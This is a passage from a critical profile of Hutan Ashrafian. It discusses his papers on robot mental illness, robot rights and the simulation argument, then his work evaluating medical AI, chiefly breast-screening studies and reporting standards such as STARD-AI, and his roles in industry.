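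### Robots with symptoms

Ashrafian ends the paper by proposing that people have an obligation, *humanité oblige*, to bring advanced robots into society fairly and humanely. Two years later, in *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?*, Ashrafian (2016) considered what this might require if a robot became mentally ill.

His example is again set on a battlefield. Five military robots report that they can't fight, though tests find no physical fault, and he describes three of them. Robot A complains of a lack of energy despite a normal battery, criticises itself and considers "auto-execution". Robot B avoids anything like combat, asks for a priest and obsessively controls the temperature and humidity around it, although it was built for all environments. Robot C can no longer work in a team and hears commands that nobody gave. By chance, investigators try a diagnostic system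 meant for humans, which identifies depression in Robot A, anxiety with post-traumatic stress in Robot B and psychosis in Robot C.

Whether the robots are ill depends on what mental illness is. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz thought that a disease must show up in objective tests of the body, so on his view the robots are not ill and have chosen to behave this way. Ashrafian replies that the tests may have missed something. This reply is stronger for computers than he makes it, because faulty software leaves the hardware intact. When two machines of the same design respond differently to the same input, the cause is often in their stored data.

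Dualists would place the disorder in the mind, which they think is not physical. Ashrafian cites split-brain operations against this view, since they have helped researchers find physical locations for parts of what people had called the mind. Eliminative materialists such as Paul Churchland deny that mental states exist, so in their view the robots would have only an electronic fault.

The philosopher George Graham's more recent theory suits robots better because it does not require a biological brain. Graham thinks that people become mentally ill when the capacities they need for wellbeing, such as forming goals and making choices, get "gummed up". The causes are partly mechanical and partly to do with the person's own reasoning. Ashrafian thinks that if robots and people developed similar disorders in similar conditions, this could support *functionalism*, the view that a mind depends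 on how something works and not on what it is made of. He admits that the robots might instead be imitating people, or that their programmers might have built human habits of thought into them.

Ashrafian concludes that only conscious beings can be mentally ill, though not all of them will be. A robot with a mental illness would therefore be conscious, and he suggests that a diagnosis could confirm this. The inference is valid but hard to use. Doctors observe symptoms, and by his own rule these amount to mental illness only if the patient is conscious, so doctors would have to establish consciousness first. Talk of despair would also be weak evidence of illness in a machine that had learned from human writing, because it could talk that way without feeling anything.

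His discussion of treatment is more useful because it would matter for any conscious software, whichever theory of illness is right. An engineer might remove a robot's symptoms by rewriting its code, but could also permanently change the individual who had them. Ashrafian thinks this could infringe the robot's rights. He also says the robot should be treated by whoever would do it best, whether a human or another AI.

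Clarke (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument: people can suffer from mental illness, a future artificial general intelligence will be a person, and so it can suffer from mental illness. Clarke defines a person as a conscious entity that can generate new knowledge. To argue that a machine could be a person, Clarke starts from the principle that modern computers, given enough resources, can simulate any physical system, including a brain. Clarke then argues that a successful simulation of a conscious brain would itself be conscious.

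Even if that is true, developers might build a general intelligence that works nothing like a brain, so it wouldn't necessarily be a person. The claim about simulation is also disputable, because Clarke assumes that consciousness is more like a calculator, which still gives real answers when simulated, than like a storm, whose simulation makes nothing wet. Ashrafian assumes less, though his argument is less tidy. He makes his conclusions conditional on consciousness and concedes that the subject may be premature or even unfalsifiable.

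### *Nature*, Rawls and the simulation argument

In 2015, Ashrafian published *Intelligent robots must uphold human rights* in *Nature*, and the title again gives the duty to robots. The following year, he cited the article alongside the responsibilities paper when he wrote about AIs' own "inherent rights", so he evidently saw robots' duties and rights as one subject.

In the early 2020s, he proposed a larger political role for AI. The philosopher John Rawls had asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. Rawls thought they would accept only inequalities that benefited the worst off. Ashrafian suggested that algorithms could work out such rules from a country's data, and imagined an island state called Aipotue ("eutopia" backwards) that tried this.

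One of his calculations is based on a model of road traffic. People travel from birth to death by one of two routes and lose healthy years on the way. Everyone on the wide route loses 10 years. The loss on the narrow route is smaller when few people take it, but rises to 10 years if everyone does. Left to themselves, they all take the narrow route and lose 10 years each. If half took each route, those on the narrow one would lose 5 years and the average loss would fall to 7.5. Ashrafian calls the difference the benefit of the veil of ignorance. But people on the wide route would still lose 10 years, so the worst off would gain nothing. The calculation minimises the average loss, which is closer to the utilitarianism that Rawls rejected.

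Rawls also thought that fair terms must come from an agreement among the people who live under them. Ashrafian would let a population change its algorithm, but people who could agree on the right changes would already be doing much of what he wanted the algorithm to do for them.

The Leeds profile claims that Ashrafian solved the simulation argument. Hamlyn Symposium repeats this and adds that law schools teach this philosophical work, but doesn't name any. The claim of a solution probably refers to a preprint, *How Many Simulations Do We Exist In?* (Ashrafian, 2020), which offered a "practical mathematical solution" to the argument.

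In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run realistic simulations of their ancestors, those that could run them almost never do, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Ashrafian used real-world evidence and projections to estimate how many simulations we might exist in, and got a much smaller number than Bostrom's argument implies.

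A smaller number need not change the conclusion. If there were only nine simulated histories for every real one, all with equal populations, a person who couldn't tell which kind they lived in should still put the chance of being simulated at 90%. The estimate would weaken the argument only if simulated people no longer greatly outnumbered real ones. Before Ashrafian's calculation, *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) had derived a formula for the probability. He offered numerical solutions to an equation, which is a more modest achievement than the profiles suggest. Bostrom (2025) was still answering common questions about the argument in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*.

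### Reception and the dispute over robot rights

Harris and Anthis published their 2021 review in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, which had published Ashrafian's AIonAI, responsibilities and mental illness papers. Ashrafian is a minor figure in the review. They cite the AIonAI paper as one of a few works on how to protect artificial beings' interests, and the responsibilities paper only as an example of terminology. They list Mark Coeckelbergh, David Gunkel and Luciano Floridi among the most influential writers. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel base moral consideration on how people relate to machines, while Floridi thinks that everything has some moral value as an informational object.

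Ashrafian's openness to robot rights was common in this literature. Harris and Anthis scored 192 of the 294 works they reviewed from 1 (forcefully against moral consideration for artificial beings) to 5 (forcefully for it), and the average was 3.8. Works by computer scientists and engineers averaged 2.6. The review probably missed many sceptics, because people who think a subject is absurd rarely write about it.

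Research on AI rights was scattered, which may have limited Ashrafian's influence. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) found that researchers often seemed unaware of others' work on the same questions. William Lycan, for instance, had lectured on the civil rights of robots in 1972 and argued in 1985 that artificial persons would have the same moral rights as people. Ashrafian's responsibilities paper does not cite Lycan, Coeckelbergh or Gunkel, though all three had published on the subject by then.

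Some critics reject robot rights altogether. According to Harris and Anthis, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) consider robot rights a matter of "first world problems" and a distraction from biased systems, exploited workers and lost privacy. Birhane and van Dijk also argue that robots are the wrong kind of thing to have rights, because being human means living in a body and taking part in social life, whereas robots are artefacts that people use in living that life. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their argument compares attachment to a care robot with attachment to a nice espresso machine. From a conservative position, Discovery Institute's *Robots Should Not Have "Rights"* (2025) treats the idea as part of a wider campaign to give rights to everything, including rivers and the moon.

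Ashrafian's arguments concern conscious, reasoning machines, so the harm that people do with simpler systems doesn't refute them, though that harm may deserve attention first. A more direct problem is that a company could use a robot's supposed responsibility to escape its own. Bryson and colleagues (2017) concluded that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" to account outweighed any interests that legal personhood might protect. Bryson (2018) would avoid the problem by not building AI to which people would have obligations.

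The roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn's view is closer to Ashrafian's than it first appears. In Discover's *Do Robots Deserve Human Rights?*, she said robots were more like a car or a toaster than a human, but made an exception for machines truly indistinguishable from people in how they feel, think and grow up in a culture. The robots Ashrafian described would meet much of that condition. He wrote as though engineers would probably build them one day, while she thought that might never happen.

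## Testing medical AI and working in industry, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Ashrafian became chief scientific adviser at the IGHI, Darzi's institute at Imperial, and finished an MBA at Warwick Business School. He later became the institute's lead for applied AI and big data. Flagship Pioneering, the American biotechnology company he joined in 2021, lists him as a former deputy director of the NHS Digital Academy, which trains health-service staff to manage new technology. His papers on robots had dealt with machines that nobody had built, but at the institute he worked on programs that hospitals might soon buy and on how to test them.

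### The 2020 breast-screening study

The best known of these programs was Google's system for reading mammograms, or breast X-rays. It estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score passes a threshold. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney and colleagues (2020) ran it on old scans from 25,856 British women and 3,097 American women whose later records showed whether they had cancer. The British scans were representative of ordinary screening, while the American set included extra cancer cases.

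The researchers compared the system's decisions with those radiologists had made at the time. Compared with the American radiologists, it reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points and false negatives by 9.4. In Britain, where two people read each scan, the reductions compared with the first reader were 1.2 and 2.7 points. That would have meant about 12 fewer false alarms for every 1,000 British women without cancer, and about 27 more cancers caught for every 1,000 women with it. The system did not beat the British readers' joint decision, but it was no worse within the margin the researchers allowed.

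In a separate test, six American radiologists read 500 of the scans. McKinney and colleagues compared them with the system using the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a reader or program rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The system scored 0.740 and the radiologists averaged 0.625. However, the radiologists may have been less careful than usual because they were reading for a study and no patient's care depended on the results.

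Ashrafian was one of 31 authors. Flagship says that he "developed an algorithm with Google" and led its move into clinical practice. The second claim is easier to support than the first. When critics later questioned how the team had built the model, the seven people who replied all worked for Google, and Ashrafian was not among them. His role in the NHS tests that followed is clearer. ISRCTN's *Can we use an artificial intelligence system to improve the quality* (2022), the public registration of one test, lists Darzi as the principal investigator and Ashrafian as the scientific contact.

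The critics objected that nobody outside the team could check the work. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, complained that the team had published no code and left gaps in its written description. For example, the description omitted the learning rate (which controls how far a network adjusts itself at each training step) for two of the system's three component networks. The team had also altered the training images at random, a common technique that can strongly affect performance, but did not give the settings. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that these omissions turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology".

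The Google employees supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They pointed out that any researcher could apply to use the British scans and another group had already published results from them. The American scans belonged to a hospital system, so Google could not share them. Much of the code was already public, and they thought the rest would be of little use outside Google's own computers. They refused to release the finished model because regulators would probably class it as a medical device, people might misuse it, and its parameters might leak information about patients. They also wanted medical technology to remain "a sustainable venture".

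This is a good answer about the settings and the British scans, but it is weaker on verification. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had suggested that a team unable to share its data should at least release the model's predictions with the true diagnoses, so that others could redo the statistics. The seven did not respond to this, and their worries about misuse hardly apply to a list of scores and outcomes.

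### The evidence in 2026

The 2020 results came from old scans, so they could not show what would happen if a screening service relied on AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that tested AI during screening, randomly assigning 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI, which was not Google's, determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

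The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings after a scan has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, but it narrowly ruled out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists had less reading to do with AI. This is the best evidence that AI can safely take over part of the work of screening, at least when used as it was in Sweden.

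Google's system would instead replace the second human reader in Britain, which has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. In March 2026, Ashrafian, Darzi and their colleagues published two linked studies of an updated version. The larger, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), analysed scans of 115,973 women from five NHS services and followed their records for 39 months. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%.

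The AI system found more cancers but also raised more false alarms, about 57 per 1,000 healthy women against 48. In Imperial's announcement, O'Hare wrote that the AI "significantly reduced false positives", which fits only some of the results. The system recalled 7.1% of women attending for the first time, while the first reader recalled 11.8%. But it recalled more women than the first reader did among those who had attended before.

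In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI increased cancer detection by about 18%, but the simulation stopped before *arbitration*. At this stage, further readers settle disagreements or, at some services, review every proposed recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested arbitration with human readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Ashrafian was the last author, a position usually held by a senior researcher. The 22 readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases drawn from 50,000 women. The table shows the share of cancers that each arrangement flagged.

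| When the cancer came to light | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The AI's advantage was in detecting cancers that people would otherwise find months or years later, but most of that advantage disappeared when arbitrators overruled the AI. After arbitration, overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The arbitrators rejected 93 cases that the AI had rightly flagged. They often had a reason, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had located the tumour. But in 24 of those 84, it had marked only the tumour. Kelly and colleagues' 18% is therefore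 a poor guide to what a screening service would gain until arbitrators can tell which of the AI's warnings are correct.

The evidence for a saving in labour was stronger. Warren and colleagues estimated that the AI arrangement would need about 40% less reading time, even though it sent 53% more cases to arbitration. They assumed that arbitrating a case takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

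The 50,000 women in the arbitration study are almost certainly among the 125,000 in the larger study. One arbitration centre has exactly the same numbers of cancers found at screening (169), between screenings (68) and at the next screening (112) as one service in the larger study, and the second centre's figures nearly match those of another service. O'Hare's total of 175,000 women for the research therefore probably counts 50,000 of them twice.

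Kelly and colleagues also ran the system live at 12 London sites, on 9,266 cases, without letting its results affect anyone's care. ISRCTN lists enrolment from November 2023 to January 2024. The researchers had set the threshold using scans from about 2016, which made the system far too sensitive. At the two services, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, still well above the human rate of 4.7% at both services.

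The system ranked the old and new scans equally well, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But its scores had shifted, so at the old threshold it recalled many more healthy women. Newer equipment may be part of the reason. In the older data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, compared with 6.3% on the older model. A hospital would have to watch for such shifts for as long as it used the system, which is hard in screening because cancers are rare and recall rates vary from week to week.

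Ashrafian called the research "the closest AI has ever come to helping reduce breast cancer deaths" in the NHS. None of the three NHS tests measured deaths, and the AI did not affect any woman's treatment in them. Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist and co-author, said the arbitration results will help the designers of EDITH, a British trial comparing several AI tools across 30 sites.

### Reporting and judging the studies

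In 2021, Ashrafian and Darzi co-wrote a review that went well beyond breast screening, *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, led by Ravi Aggarwal at Imperial. Deep learning is the method behind most image-reading AI. Aggarwal and colleagues found 503 studies and pooled 279 in meta-analyses: 82 on eye disease, 82 on breast disease and 115 on lung disease. The systems looked very accurate, with AUCs from 0.933 to 1 for eye disease, 0.864 to 0.937 for lung nodules and lung cancer, and 0.868 to 0.909 for breast cancer.

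Aggarwal and colleagues questioned these figures. The studies differed so much in their methods, terms and measures of success that a pooled average had no clear meaning. Many had tested a program only on images from the same source as its training data, where it can do well by relying on quirks of one hospital's scanners. Aggarwal's team concluded that the literature probably overstated the systems' accuracy, and called for a reporting standard written for AI.

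The later NHS work shows why a standard matters. Kelly and colleagues calculated the sensitivity of Google's system in two ways, using the same program and scans. It was 54.1% when they counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, and 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at the original screening. A reader who saw only the second figure might think the system much better than a rival that scored 60% on the stricter count.

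The narrower count also favours human readers. Before arbitration, the two human readers in Warren and colleagues' study flagged 100% of the cancers found at screening. That result was almost guaranteed, because a cancer entered that group only if a reader had noticed something.

STARD-AI is a checklist of what researchers should report in studies like these. It extends STARD, a checklist for studies of any diagnostic test, which covers matters such as how researchers chose patients and established who was really ill. The additions cover where the data came from and how the researchers divided it, which version of the AI they tested and how, and whether it worked equally well for different groups of people. The final version has 18 new or modified items.

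The guideline took about five years to write. A steering group announced the project in 2020, and *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) set out the plan. The team would collect possible items from the literature, experts and patients, then ask a large panel to vote on them in rounds, a method known as a Delphi process. More than 240 people took part, and *Nature Medicine* published the guideline in September 2025. Leeds University Business School says that Ashrafian "leads" the project. He was central to it, but Viknesh Sounderajah, also at Imperial, is the first author of both the plan and the guideline.

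Alan Karthikesalingam and Shravya Shetty, two of the Google employees who had defended keeping the breast-screening model closed, also co-wrote the plan. There is a case for including developers, because they know where such studies can go wrong, but they also have an interest in what the rules demand. A reporting checklist could not have settled the 2020 dispute, because it can require researchers to disclose whether their code is available but not to release it.

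*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) raises other limitations of the checklist, which is long, gives authors little detailed instruction, and may quickly become outdated as the technology changes. It will also do little good unless journals require it.

A clearly reported study can still be unsound, for example if the researchers tested a program on its own training images. QUADAS-AI is meant to help reviewers judge this kind of problem. Reviewers use the existing tool, QUADAS-2, to assess bias in four areas: the choice of patients, the test itself, the method of establishing the true diagnosis, and the timing and handling of cases. In 2021, Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues proposed an AI version with added questions, such as whether the researchers had tried the program on data from another source. Reviewers soon began to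 use the proposed questions, but in a 2024 protocol Ahmad Guni, Ashrafian and others still described the full tool as in development.

Both projects continue the statistical approach of his modified Turing test, but they concern accuracy rather than resemblance to a doctor. Flagship says he also works with NICE on standards for assessing medical AI. NICE advises the NHS on which treatments are worth paying for.

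### Companies and preemptive medicine

Ashrafian's first company grew out of his obesity research. In 2017 he co-founded Oxford Medical Products and became its chief medical officer. The company set out to treat obesity with a hydrogel, a material that swells as it absorbs water. By temporarily filling the stomach, the hydrogel might reduce appetite without an operation, although his gastric bypass research suggests that it would not reproduce all the effects of surgery.

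In September 2020, he became chief medical officer of British American Tobacco. Its American subsidiary, Kentucky BioProcessing, was developing a COVID-19 vaccine whose key ingredient it grew in tobacco plants. The company had already announced the project that April, and no regulator had approved the vaccine when he left in August 2021. In later profiles, Leeds University Business School credits him with developing "novel bio-incubator COVID vaccines" and the Hamlyn Symposium with "novel plant biological" ones, but neither mentions the tobacco company. Flagship's list of his past posts also omits it.

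He then joined Flagship, which creates and funds biotechnology companies and is best known for starting Moderna. He became chief scientific officer of its preemptive health initiative, where he again worked with Darzi. The initiative had begun before Ashrafian arrived. In 2024 it was in its fifth year, and Darzi had been its chairman "since its infancy" (Flagship Pioneering, 2024). The initiative includes Harbinger Health, which is developing blood tests for early cancer, and Apriori Bio, which tries to predict how viruses will mutate. In August 2024, Flagship appointed Raj Panjabi, a former White House health official, to lead the initiative.

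Ashrafian has also been chief medical officer of YourBio Health, a Flagship company that makes devices for collecting small blood samples from the skin. Pharma's Almanac lists the post without giving dates.

Ashrafian uses *preemptive medicine* to mean treating people before they have a disease. In pharmaphorum's *Pre-emptive medicine*, he described a predictive model that would detect the earliest biological signal of a condition and estimate when it would develop. Doctors could then intervene to change its course. Ordinary screening looks for a disease that has already begun, which may need surgery or chemotherapy. He thinks much earlier action could be gentler, "a therapeutic nudge, rather than a therapeutic hammer".

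A gentle treatment would need to be very safe, because most people who took it would gain nothing. Suppose a test identifies 1,000 people who each have a 20% chance of developing a disease, and a pill halves that chance. The pill would prevent the disease in 100 people, another 100 would still develop it, and 800 would have stayed well without the pill. If it seriously harmed one person in ten, it would injure as many people as it protected. Researchers need large trials to detect harms much rarer than that.

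But Ashrafian thinks preemptive medicine can't always wait for trials. He told pharmaphorum that if every disease required a 20-year randomized trial, "we would need another 100 years before we did anything", and asked for more "nuanced" evidence. He has a point about slow diseases. Researchers can sometimes get an earlier answer by measuring something that comes before the outcome they care about, as the Swedish team did when it counted interval cancers instead of deaths. That works only if the early measure reliably predicts the later one. For a new biological signal in healthy people, researchers have to establish that link first, which may itself take years of follow-up.

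### Posts as of late 2026

Ashrafian's profiles list different current posts, partly because several are old copies of the same text. Flagship's profile is undated. The latest dated evidence for his job there is from 2025, when SXSW London, a technology and culture festival, introduced him as the current chief scientific officer of "Preemptive Health and Medicine".

He still gave Imperial's IGHI as his affiliation in March 2026, when O'Hare quoted him about the breast-screening studies. SXSW London had called him an Honorary Senior Research Fellow there in 2025. Honorary fellows usually have their main job elsewhere, which fits his work for Flagship. Leeds University Business School and Hamlyn Symposium give his title as Lead for Applied AI and Big Data, but their pages are undated. Flagship describes his post as chief scientific adviser as a past one.

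His chair at Leeds is probably part-time. The business school lists him as Professor of Research Impact, but the Hamlyn Symposium and the Law Society of Scotland call him a visiting professor. None of these pages is dated, so they don't show whether he still held the chair in late 2026.
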